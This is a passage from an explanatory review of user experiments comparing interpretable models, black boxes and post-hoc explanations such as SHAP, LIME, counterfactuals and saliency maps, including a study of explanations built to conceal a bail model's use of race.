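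The comparisons between the three forest groups are cleaner, because all three saw the same predictions. Both explanations raised the weight of advice by about 0.13 and lowered the final error, although only LIME's effect on the error was significant. Following the model more closely was the right choice here, since even the LIME group would probably have done better by copying the forest, whose average error was 2.90. Each group had only 20 people and five students to judge, so a few unusual participants could have changed any of these figures.

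### Anticipating two readable models and two black boxes

To avoid the effect of accuracy, Bell and colleagues asked people about the model instead of the true answer. They ran the study twice, with 168 people each time. Workers in primary and secondary education saw models that predicted failing students, and real estate workers saw models that predicted expensive houses. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order.

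One group had a decision tree and saw its diagram, another had a linear regression and saw its formula, and the other two had a random forest, one with SHAP charts and one without. Every display also listed the features, shaded by their overall importance to the model. Even people with the "unexplained" forest therefore knew which features mattered most to it, which many users of a real black box don't know.

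Participants predicted whether each model would classify a given student as failing or a given house as expensive, which tested whether they could simulate the model. They also said which feature they thought was most important to the model overall, then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

On both questions, people did about as well on average with interpretable models as with black boxes, and no difference was statistically significant. However, they found the interpretable models more confusing. Results differed greatly between displays. The right answers to the second question were the student's first-year grade and the house's quality grade.

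| Display, in addition to the feature list | Named the most important feature: students | Named the most important feature: houses | Found the model confusing: students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, nothing more | 87% | 63% | 20% |
| Forest with SHAP chart | 96% | 85% | 38% |
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% | 53% |
| Decision tree diagram | 78% | 26% | 27% |

Only 20 of the 76 people who saw the decision tree for house prices gave the right answer. Most of the others chose the living area or the above-ground size of the house. Bell and colleagues explain that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch.

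The feature at the top of a decision tree is not always the most important one. A common way to score a feature's importance is to add up how much all the splits on it improve the tree's predictions. Suppose the first split, on living area, reduces the error by 40 units, and each branch then splits on the house's grade, which reduces the error by another 25 units in each branch. Living area is at the top, but grade has the higher score, 50 against 40. The shaded list gave participants the answer, but many of them apparently trusted the diagram instead, where the top feature looks the most important.

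The question may also have misled some people. It came with a particular student or house, and some participants named the feature that mattered most for that case, not for the model as a whole. People with SHAP charts would rarely have answered wrongly for this reason, because the feature at the top of the chart was almost always the most important one overall too.

The results for simulation differed between the two studies. In the student study, people did best with the unexplained forest. In the house study, they did best with the forest and SHAP charts, and people with the unexplained forest did significantly worse than people with the tree. Averaging the results for the two forest conditions hides these differences. The advantage of SHAP for houses is not surprising, because a SHAP chart for the house in question nearly reveals the answer.

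It is less clear why teachers could anticipate a forest without an explanation. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the other displays overloaded people. In the student study, those who found their model confusing did worse at predicting it, except when they had the unexplained forest. But people who struggled for other reasons would also have called the model confusing, so this does not show that the information caused their mistakes. Teachers may also not have needed to see how the model worked, since they know that students with poor first-year grades often fail, and an accurate model will usually predict the same. People can predict a complex model well when it follows an idea they already have, as in the social media feed experiment in the previous section.

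The finding of no difference is also weaker than it sounds. Each person answered only one yes-or-no question about each model's output, so the study could not have detected small differences, and the two questions do not test whether people make better decisions. Bell and colleagues add that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. However, the black box that stands out in their accuracy table is XGBoost, and participants saw the random forest instead. The random forest's precision was 0.70 on the student data, the same as the linear regression's, and 0.78 on the housing data, the same as the tree's.

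### One model in two forms

*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared people who had a black box with people who had an interpretable model. The study found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

They also accounted for what participants believed before seeing the model. Suppose a person is 80% sure that a hotel review is fake, and a model that is right 70% of the time classifies it as genuine. Combining the two gives a probability of about 63% that the review is fake, so the person should keep their answer, and switching would be overreliance. If they had been only 60% sure at first, the probability would fall to about 39%, and they should switch.

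In a companion experiment, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gave people the same model in two forms. One was a set of rules joined by "or", which logicians call disjunctive normal form, and the other was a score. A model that flags risky loans shows how two such forms can be equivalent:

- Rules: flag the loan if the applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, or has missed a payment and has a new job, or has high debt and has a new job.
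- Score: give one point each for a missed payment, high debt and a new job, and flag the loan if the total is at least 2.

Both versions flag the same loans, so they are equally accurate and equally faithful. Yet participants in the experiment relied more on the score than on the rules and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers gave the score decimal weights, which made it look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the loan example, the weights could be 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 with a threshold of 1.9. Any two of them still reach the threshold and no single one does, so the decisions would not change.

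Because the model stayed the same, only the form can explain the difference. Most likely, a score with whole numbers looks easy and complete, so people stop checking it. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people shown the short formula stayed closest to its mistaken price. Designers shouldn't necessarily make models look harder, because people who rely less on a model also lose some of the benefit when it is right. The better form depends on how often the model errs and how serious the errors are.

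Asking people whether they understand a model would probably not reveal such effects. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested an equation that multiplies features together, and three simplified versions of it, for loan decisions and fraud detection. With all four forms, people correctly answered between 92% and 100% of questions about how a given feature affected the prediction. People who worked in finance and risk preferred a version called the directional rule in 57% of cases and the points version in 29%, while AI researchers preferred points in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. The directional rule lost less accuracy than the points version that the researchers favored. The four forms did not all make the same predictions, unlike the two in the 2024 experiment.

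### Seeing the model or being able to change its answer

A model can only help people who are willing to use it. Many prefer their own judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its answers slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment with a new task and added an interpretable model to test whether transparency also makes people more willing to use an algorithm.

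The 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, from the time, the type of day and the weather. They could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions. The model was a generalized additive model with six features and an average error of about 80 bikes, compared with an average demand of 190. All participants knew the model's average error. Half of them saw the curves for all six features before they started, while for the others the same model was a black box.

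The researchers also varied how people could use the model's predictions. One group had to choose between using the model's answers unchanged and predicting alone, before making the first of 20 predictions. Another group had the same choice but could adjust the model's answers by up to 50 bikes. The last group always saw the model's answer and could change it as they liked.

People chose the model much more often when they could adjust its answers (74%) than when they couldn't (51%). Seeing the curves made almost no difference, with 64% choosing the visible model and 60% the hidden one. The table shows the average error of the final predictions, in bikes.

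| What people could do | Curves visible | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged, or predict alone | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust by up to 50 bikes, or predict alone | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Adjust freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Every group's average error was above the model's error of 80. In one group, people had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or predict without it, so those who chose the model had the same error it did. If that was about 80, those who predicted without it must have been off by about 180 on average. Whether people used the model therefore mattered far more than anything they learned from its curves.

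The groups that saw the curves did a little better in all three rows, by 6 to 15 bikes, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Any benefit of transparency was much smaller than the benefit of control, but the experiment doesn't rule one out. The curves may have taught people how demand changes over the day or with temperature, which those who then predicted alone could use.

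Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the researchers did not check how closely they looked. Professionals may not look closely either. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners, in which those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

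Everyone had the same model, so this design separates the effect of transparency from that of accuracy. However, it cannot show how an interpretable model compares with a complex one, because the hidden model was as simple as the visible one and no group had a post-hoc explanation.

### How explainable people think a model is

Textbooks and surveys often draw a curve, from linear regression to neural networks, on which models become less explainable as they become more accurate. Herm and colleagues checked this curve against the opinions of medical students. One hundred students looked at models that predicted heart disease from 13 patient features, and 101 others looked at the models for brain scans described above. For each model, they saw a picture of how it reached a prediction, using only what the model itself could provide, and rated how good the explanation was from 1 to 7.

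| Model | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

Students rated the tree and the forest highest, the linear regression and the support vector machine lower, and the neural network lowest. A support vector machine separates two groups of cases with a boundary that depends mostly on the cases closest to it. The ratings fall into clusters instead of along a curve. Linear regression got mediocre ratings, although in theory it is at the explainable end.

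The students probably rated the random forest highly because the drawing they saw was readable. The forest had 100 trees, and the drawing left out most of the model, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether people could follow the model itself. They do show that a partial picture can make a black box look nearly as understandable as a single tree.

The size of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in any one study depends partly on how well its simple models suited the task. On the brain scans, linear regression was right 44% of the time, while a program that always answered "no tumor" would have been right about 55% of the time. Linear regression gives each pixel a weight, which is a poor way to read a scan, and few people would propose it as the interpretable alternative. It was also 11 points less accurate than a single tree on the heart data, but slightly more accurate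 than the tree in the work on students and houses.

In a second experiment, 98 other students rated the neural network for brain scans with post-hoc explanations added. When the explanation highlighted the part of the scan that mattered, the median rating rose from 2 to 6. That is higher than the tree's rating of 4 for the same kind of scans, though the ratings came from different people. Herm and colleagues measured only opinions and acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations improved people's work. In the meal experiment described earlier, such opinions predicted performance poorly.

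### What a better experiment would separate

An organization that replaces an interpretable model with an explained black box changes the size of the model, the kind of explanation and the predictions, all at the same time. An experiment can pull these apart by giving each size of model each kind of explanation:

| | No explanation | Post-hoc explanation, such as SHAP | The model's own structure |
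|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | A | B | C |
| Large model | D | E | F |

The usual question, whether people do better with an interpretable model or an explained black box, compares C with E. The difference between them is the sum of two steps:

C − E = (C − B) + (B − E)

C − B is the effect of replacing a post-hoc explanation with the model's own structure, for the same model. B − E is the effect of model size, for the same explanation method. If these effects have opposite signs, C and E could be equal even though both the model and the explanation affect performance.

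None of the experiments in this section includes group B, a small model with a post-hoc explanation. The studies of grades and of students and houses have C, D and E. The bike experiment has A and C. The 2024 experiment on rules and scores has only C, in different forms. Group F, a large model with all its workings on screen, would show whether seeing inside a model is enough to help people or whether they must also be able to follow it.

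The predictions also have to be the same in every group, or differences in accuracy will distort the comparison, as they did with the grades. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this by building a long model that gives the same answers as a short one. Researchers can also train a simple and a complex model separately and use only the cases where they agree.

Selecting only cases where the two models agree removes every case where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that, over 100 cases, the simple model is right 85 times and the complex one 88 times. They disagree on nine cases, where the complex model is right six times and the simple one three times. On the other 91 cases, both are right 82 times, so both are about 90% accurate. The comparison is fair on those 91 cases, but it leaves out the six where the complex model could have helped and the three where the simple model would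 have been the safer choice.

A complete experiment would therefore have two parts. In the first, all groups would see the same predictions, which would show the separate effects of model size and explanation. In the second, each model would make its own predictions, which would show what an organization would gain or lose by switching. Both parts would need a group of people working without any model, and enough wrong predictions to measure error detection. A bank choosing a system would mostly need the second part, but a designer deciding whether to change the model or the display would need the first.

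Such an experiment would have to be large. The bike experiment, which also had six groups, would have needed 1,289 people, or about 215 per group, to detect a small effect of transparency. The study of grades had 20 per group.

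## Does it matter which method explains a black box?

An organization that has chosen a black box must still decide whether to show SHAP values, a counterfactual, a few similar cases, a heatmap or nothing beside the model's predictions. Studies that compare these options avoid the main problem with the experiments in the previous section, because every group gets predictions of the same quality. Most also include a group that sees only the predictions.

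### Adding a rule to a prediction

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 Mechanical Turk workers judge 50 people each. Half of the workers decided whether people in American census data had a high income, and the other half whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years. In each half, a third worked alone, a third saw a black box's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor. An anchor is an if-then rule that uses a few features of the case and determines the prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

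On the census data, where the model was right about 84% of the time, seeing its prediction made people more accurate, and adding the anchor made no reliable difference (p = 0.28). On the COMPAS data, where the model was right about 69% of the time, neither the prediction alone nor the prediction with an anchor reliably improved on the 63.7% accuracy people reached without the model.

The model's accuracy had a much clearer effect. Each person saw a random set of cases, so some people worked with a model that happened to be right more often. For every extra percentage point of model accuracy, people were about 0.7 points more accurate, with or without anchors. Some of this link may exist only because cases that are easy for the model are also easy for people. Of the 200 participants who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the model on the cases they saw, and four of them had anchors.

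### SHAP and counterfactuals in pretrial decisions

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) also used the COMPAS data to compare two kinds of explanation in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* They asked 559 Mechanical Turk workers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely 30 defendants were to commit another crime before trial. The black box was a set of boosted decision trees that used six features, such as age and prior convictions.

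One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the model's risk score. Two groups saw the score with three counterfactuals that would have moved it between "high risk" and "not high risk". Any feature could change in the diverse version, but only age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge could change in the selective version. The last two groups saw the score with SHAP explanations, one listing all the features in order of influence and the other listing only the strongest feature in each direction.

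Each estimate earned 1 − (f − o)², where f is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. Someone who put the chance at 70% for a defendant who did reoffend scored 0.91. Ibrahim and colleagues then calculated each group's gain:

gain = (group's score − score of people without the model) / (model's score − score of people without the model)

A gain of 0 means the group did no better than people working alone, and a gain of 1 means it did as well as the model.

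| What participants saw | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and all SHAP features | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and strongest SHAP features | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Every group with the model did better than people without it, but no explanation improved on the score alone. Some explanations seemed to help in other ways. Only people shown diverse counterfactuals rated the model's accuracy in line with how accurate it had been on their cases. They also did better than people shown only the score on the defendants the model got wrong. Only people shown the full SHAP list rated the model's fairness in line with the gap between its false alarms for Black and white defendants. No group's reliance on the model tracked its fairness, and no display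 improved accuracy, fairness and reliability together.

The evidence for these separate benefits is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues ran many tests on groups of roughly 90 people, and at the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests will be significant even when there is no real effect. A link that is significant in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the two groups differ. People shown counterfactuals did better on the model's errors but gained less overall, which could simply be because they relied less on the model.

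Participants had more complaints about counterfactuals than about SHAP. One wrote that counterfactuals described how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did. Others found the imagined defendants too unlike the real one, with very different ages or unrelated crimes.

### Seven formats, one level of performance

Complaints like these may concern the output of a particular program more than the type of explanation. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, removed that problem by writing all the explanations themselves. Their 286 participants answered commonsense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual robot that was right 70% of the time. Seven groups got a different explanation each:

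- a sentence naming the most relevant feature
- a counterfactual
- a small decision tree
- a probability for each answer
- the share of experts who chose each answer
- three similar cases
- a relevance score for each feature

An eighth group got the suggestions without an explanation. Afterward, everyone rated 30 statements about how understandable the robot was, for a total score between 30 and 210. Counterfactuals scored highest at 177, no explanation scored 158, and probabilities scored lowest at 145. Only counterfactuals scored reliably higher than no explanation.

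The explanation format had no detectable effect on accuracy, time, trust or how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, whether those suggestions were right or wrong. People who found the robot more understandable were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.15, so the ratings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. With about 36 people per group, the experiment would have missed small differences. It also didn't use a real model, so its explanations were tidier than real ones, which can cite odd features or contradict one another.

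### How well people read LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both produce a bar for each feature, but people may not read the two charts equally well. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* with 46 people who had experience in machine learning or data science, most of whom had not used explanation methods like these before. A neural network sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices using five features. In a trial run, people had relied on their own knowledge of things like crime rates to answer, so the researchers replaced the features' names with codes.

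Participants studied three homes with explained predictions, then answered questions about how the features affected the predictions for two new homes. They earned two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. SHAP users averaged 13.7 points and LIME users 11.4, but the difference was not reliable.

The network classified one of the new homes with high confidence, while the other lay near its decision boundary, the line between two predicted classes. SHAP users scored 8.18 on the high-confidence home and 5.55 on the one near the boundary, a significant drop, while LIME users scored 5.42 and 6.0. Near a boundary, the features' contributions nearly cancel out, which may make a SHAP chart harder to sum up. The test had only one home of each kind, so another difference between them could explain the drop.

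Participants then tried to predict the network's output for two homes that it had misclassified. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 20 of 48, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. After Jalali and colleagues showed them explanations of counterfactual and misclassified homes near the boundary, correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Participants answered the same questions about the same two homes both times, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

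According to interviews with the participants, much of the confusion came from the charts. LIME gave a range for each feature, such as "between 0.26 and 0.36", and the range changed from home to home even when the predicted class was the same. The scale of the SHAP charts varied, so a feature with a tiny contribution could have a long bar.

### Four attribution methods on two datasets

Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*, tested whether such differences affect decisions by applying four feature attribution methods to the same neural network. They used LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over many slightly altered copies of a case, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. The 371 participants judged either German credit applicants or defendants who might reoffend. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

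| What participants saw | Credit | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Prediction and SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| Prediction and SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| Prediction and Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Model alone | 67.5% | 59.5% |

On the credit data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the largest improvements of any attribution method discussed in this section, and people who had them outperformed the model. Most of SHAP's 13-point advantage over showing the prediction alone came from people accepting the model's correct predictions more often. People with SHAP overruled the model when it was right in 4.4% of all cases, compared with 14.3% for people who saw only the prediction, and followed it when it was wrong in 19.8% of all cases, compared with 23.4%.

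None of these findings carried over to the defendant data, where results for the four methods were within about five points of one another and close to those for the prediction alone. Each group had only about 30 people, and the SHAP group spent less than four seconds on each credit applicant. An effect that large from such quick decisions needs to be replicated before anyone chooses SHAP because of it.

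### The same fraud analysts reach two results

These participants all judged cases outside their own work, but two experiments on card fraud used fraud analysts. An online retailer used a random forest to score each payment for risk. The system approved payments with low scores, declined those with high scores, and sent the uncertain ones to analysts.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three of these analysts reviewed payments with the payment data alone, with the data and the model's score, and with the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree in the forest and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the splits that use it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe,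 Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which the same analysts reviewed new payments under conditions closer to their normal work. In the table, regret is the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

| What analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds | 2024: correct | 2024: regret | 2024: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
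| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2021, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In 2024, the score made them faster and more accurate, although it did not reliably reduce regret. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14.

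The size of the 2021 gain depends on how accurate analysts were when they saw only the score. They were right 51% of the time, but that figure comes from 200 payments and has a margin of error of about seven points either way. No single method's gain over that baseline was statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 payments for each display.

They also restored the real proportion of fraud. Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent, while the true rate among reviewed payments was about 15%. When fraud is rarer, accuracy depends more on correctly approving legitimate payments. In 2024, analysts with only the data caught 48.6% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 18.7% of the legitimate payments. With LIME they caught 38.7% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. At a 15% fraud rate, this makes analysts with LIME about seven points more accurate. With an even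 split, the same detection and error rates would give an accuracy of 65.0% with only the data and 65.4% with LIME.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because at a fraud rate of 15% an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. Regret is based on money instead. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of approving a fraudulent $100 payment at $300, including fees, penalties and further fraud. They set the cost of blocking a legitimate $100 payment at $80, because the customer may pay another way or return later. In the 2024 experiment, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from that of the score alone.

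The 2024 experiment also let analysts refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and counted each referral as 600 seconds. The score cut referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per payment.

The displays with random features and irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address, served as placebos. Analysts did about as well with them as with real explanations. The comparison is imperfect because the analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

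Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The LIME figures show that the fraud rate and the choice of measure are enough by themselves to reverse a comparison. Their null result also rests on a small sample. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the drop from 49% caught with the score alone to 38% with SHAP is about eight frauds, too few to distinguish from chance.

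### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations help comes from image tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments with people doing their usual kind of work. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In each experiment, everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 from the same model, and half also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed.

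| | Boards: score | Boards: score and heatmap | X-rays: score | X-rays: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps didn't slow people down in either experiment. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, and the results held when they put back the participants they had excluded. A repeat of the factory task with untrained online workers showed a gain of 6.3 points.

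The factory workers improved in every respect with heatmaps, and almost three quarters of those who had them beat the model. The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, but they raised false alarms on about 23% of the healthy X-rays, compared with 32% without them. They also overruled fewer of the model's errors, so their overall improvement came from accepting its correct answers more often.

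The figures on wrong predictions come from very few images. Judging by the model's reported accuracy, it misjudged only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The factory result on error detection could therefore depend on what those five boards looked like. The evidence that heatmaps helped overall is much stronger because it comes from all the images.

### Similar pictures and wrong answers

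A larger image experiment found no such gain. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 online workers to tell apart three wild bee species that people often confuse. Each person labeled ten photographs alone, then ten with a neural network's help, then ten alone again.

For the middle ten photographs, everyone saw the network's prediction, and some groups also saw an explanation. Two groups saw patches of visual concepts, marked as relevant or not. Two others saw the three most similar training photographs that the network had classified in a similar way. People were more accurate with the network's help, but those who saw explanations did about as well as those who didn't. Nobody seems to have learned from the predictions or the explanations, since accuracy was no better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten.

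Explanations did affect how often people accepted the network's errors. People who saw only the prediction accepted 47% of the errors, and those who also saw the network's confidence accepted 52%. These figures were 45% and 48% with concepts, and 63% and 69% with similar photographs. Seeing three similar photographs beside a wrong label probably made the label seem well supported, and laypeople had no independent way to check the photographs.

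### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

The heatmaps in the factory and X-ray experiments were saliency maps. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of such maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that compared them with no explanation, 26 found that the maps helped, 33 found no effect and 14 found that they hurt. These counts overlap because one study can find a benefit on one measure and harm on another. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and barely half of all the studies reported a statistical analysis.

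The task mattered more than the method used to produce the saliency map. The maps were most consistently useful for finding flaws in a model, such as recognizing an object by its background. AI developers said they used them to form and test guesses about what a network had learned. When people had to classify the images themselves, the maps helped less often, and usually only when the model was right. The radiologists fit this pattern, but the factory workers did not, because they also caught more of the model's errors.

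In 19 of the 25 studies that compared saliency maps with an extended version or another type of explanation, the alternative did better. This may overstate the advantage of the alternatives, because about half of the publications included a user study mainly to evaluate a new technique. Müller also found that few studies involved domain experts, so the factory and hospital evidence is unusual.

### Differences that recur and differences that do not

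People's opinions of explanations repeatedly fail to match how well they perform with them. The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. In the pretrial experiment, people who found the explanations more useful were not more accurate. Opinions also differ between tasks. Counterfactuals got the best ratings in Silva and colleagues' experiment, but selective counterfactuals got the lowest ratings for usefulness in the pretrial experiment.

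Neither LIME nor SHAP has been consistently better. SHAP did much better on credit decisions, LIME did slightly better on the defendants, and the fraud analysts did about equally well with either. Example-based explanations have also had mixed results. Similar photographs led people to copy the network's errors about bees, whereas in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people shown similar meals resisted the AI's errors better than people shown ingredient lists. Most adults can roughly judge how fatty a meal is by looking at it, but few can tell one mining bee from another, so only the people judging meals could compare the examples with what they already knew.

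That contrast agrees with a suggestion by Fok and Weld (2023), which Müller cites, that explanations help only as far as they let people verify a prediction. A worker who sees a bright patch on a circuit board can look there and find the missing part. An analyst who reads that a feature raised the fraud score learns what the model counted, but still has to work out whether the payment is fraudulent. The idea would also explain why heatmaps helped factory workers with the model's errors more than they helped radiologists, since a lesion is harder to confirm by eye than a missing component. It fits the credit result less well, because SHAP bars gave participants little to check. A direct test would have to vary how easily people can check an explanation while keeping the model and the cases the same.

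## What happens when an explanation is inaccurate or incomplete?

The fraud analysts in the previous section did about as well with random explanations as with real ones, which raises the question of whether an explanation's accuracy matters to the reader. An explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its output or about the case itself, for example by saying that a brown-headed bird has a gray head. Even an accurate explanation can leave out something the reader needs.

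### Why a post-hoc explanation can misstate a model

A built-in explanation is the model's own calculation, so it cannot misstate the model. A post-hoc method reconstructs that calculation, and its explanation is inaccurate when the method runs the model on too few inputs or when the form of the explanation is too simple for the model.

An inaccurate explanation can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. Mumuni and Mumuni describe an influential 2018 test in which researchers randomized the weights of image classifiers, erasing what the classifiers had learned. Many saliency methods still produced much the same maps.

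An exact explanation avoids this problem but can still mislead. One way to chart feature importance is to drop the signs from a formula's coefficients and scale them to add up to 1. The price formula has coefficients of 4 for floor area and −10 for distance, so the bars would be 0.29 and 0.71. Both are correct, but a reader might conclude that distance matters more than area, or that it raises the price. The chart doesn't show the minus sign, or that one coefficient is per square meter and the other per kilometer. Among the three apartments in the first section, differences in area change the predicted price by up to $240,000 and differences in distance by up to $80,000.

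### A model that uses race, explained without it

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced explanations that hid what a model was doing. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and race and gender were their clear choices to ignore. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted. One of its rules classified African American men who paid no rent as risky.

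This model was a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show the rules to some participants and treat the model as a black box for the others. They produced three post-hoc explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the model. Each of 41 students saw either the real model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender included | Wanted features included | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
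|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The program that generated the explanations searches a list of conditions for a short set of rules that matches the model's outputs as often as possible. To hide race and gender, the researchers deleted every condition that mentioned them. For the last explanation in the table, they also made the program favor the features that students wanted. The rules still matched the model in about 98% of cases because other features correlated with race and gender could stand in for them.

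An explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching every one of the model's predictions, and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose that two features always have the same value, and a model flags everyone whose second feature is zero or more. An explanation that names the first feature instead will agree with the model in every case, although the model never uses that feature.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when such an explanation must exist. The best explanation without the forbidden features disagrees with the model in at most

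d + 2r + k

of all cases. Here d is the disagreement of the best explanation that may use any feature, and r is how often the model disagrees with its closest substitute that does without the forbidden features. The last term, k, is the extra error from keeping those features out of the explanation of the substitute. If d and r are 1% and k is 0.5%, the misleading explanation has a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

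Students who saw race and gender in a post-hoc explanation distrusted the model about as much as those who saw its real rules, so the problem was the omission of race and gender, not the use of a post-hoc explanation. Only about ten people saw each version, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 10% versus 70%. Ordinary explanation methods are not designed to omit race, but one that favors short explanations could still leave it out if a correlated feature predicts the model's output equally well. ProPublica may have made the opposite mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.

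Six more students could explore the model with the same program, which can show, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure an effect, and in practice a user would have to think of checking for race.

### Reading too much into an exact explanation

The law students were misled by rules that the model did not follow. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people also draw false conclusions from exact explanations. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw explanations of either a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. There were four kinds:

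- the model itself, as a tree diagram or a formula with its coefficients
- a bar chart of feature importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual

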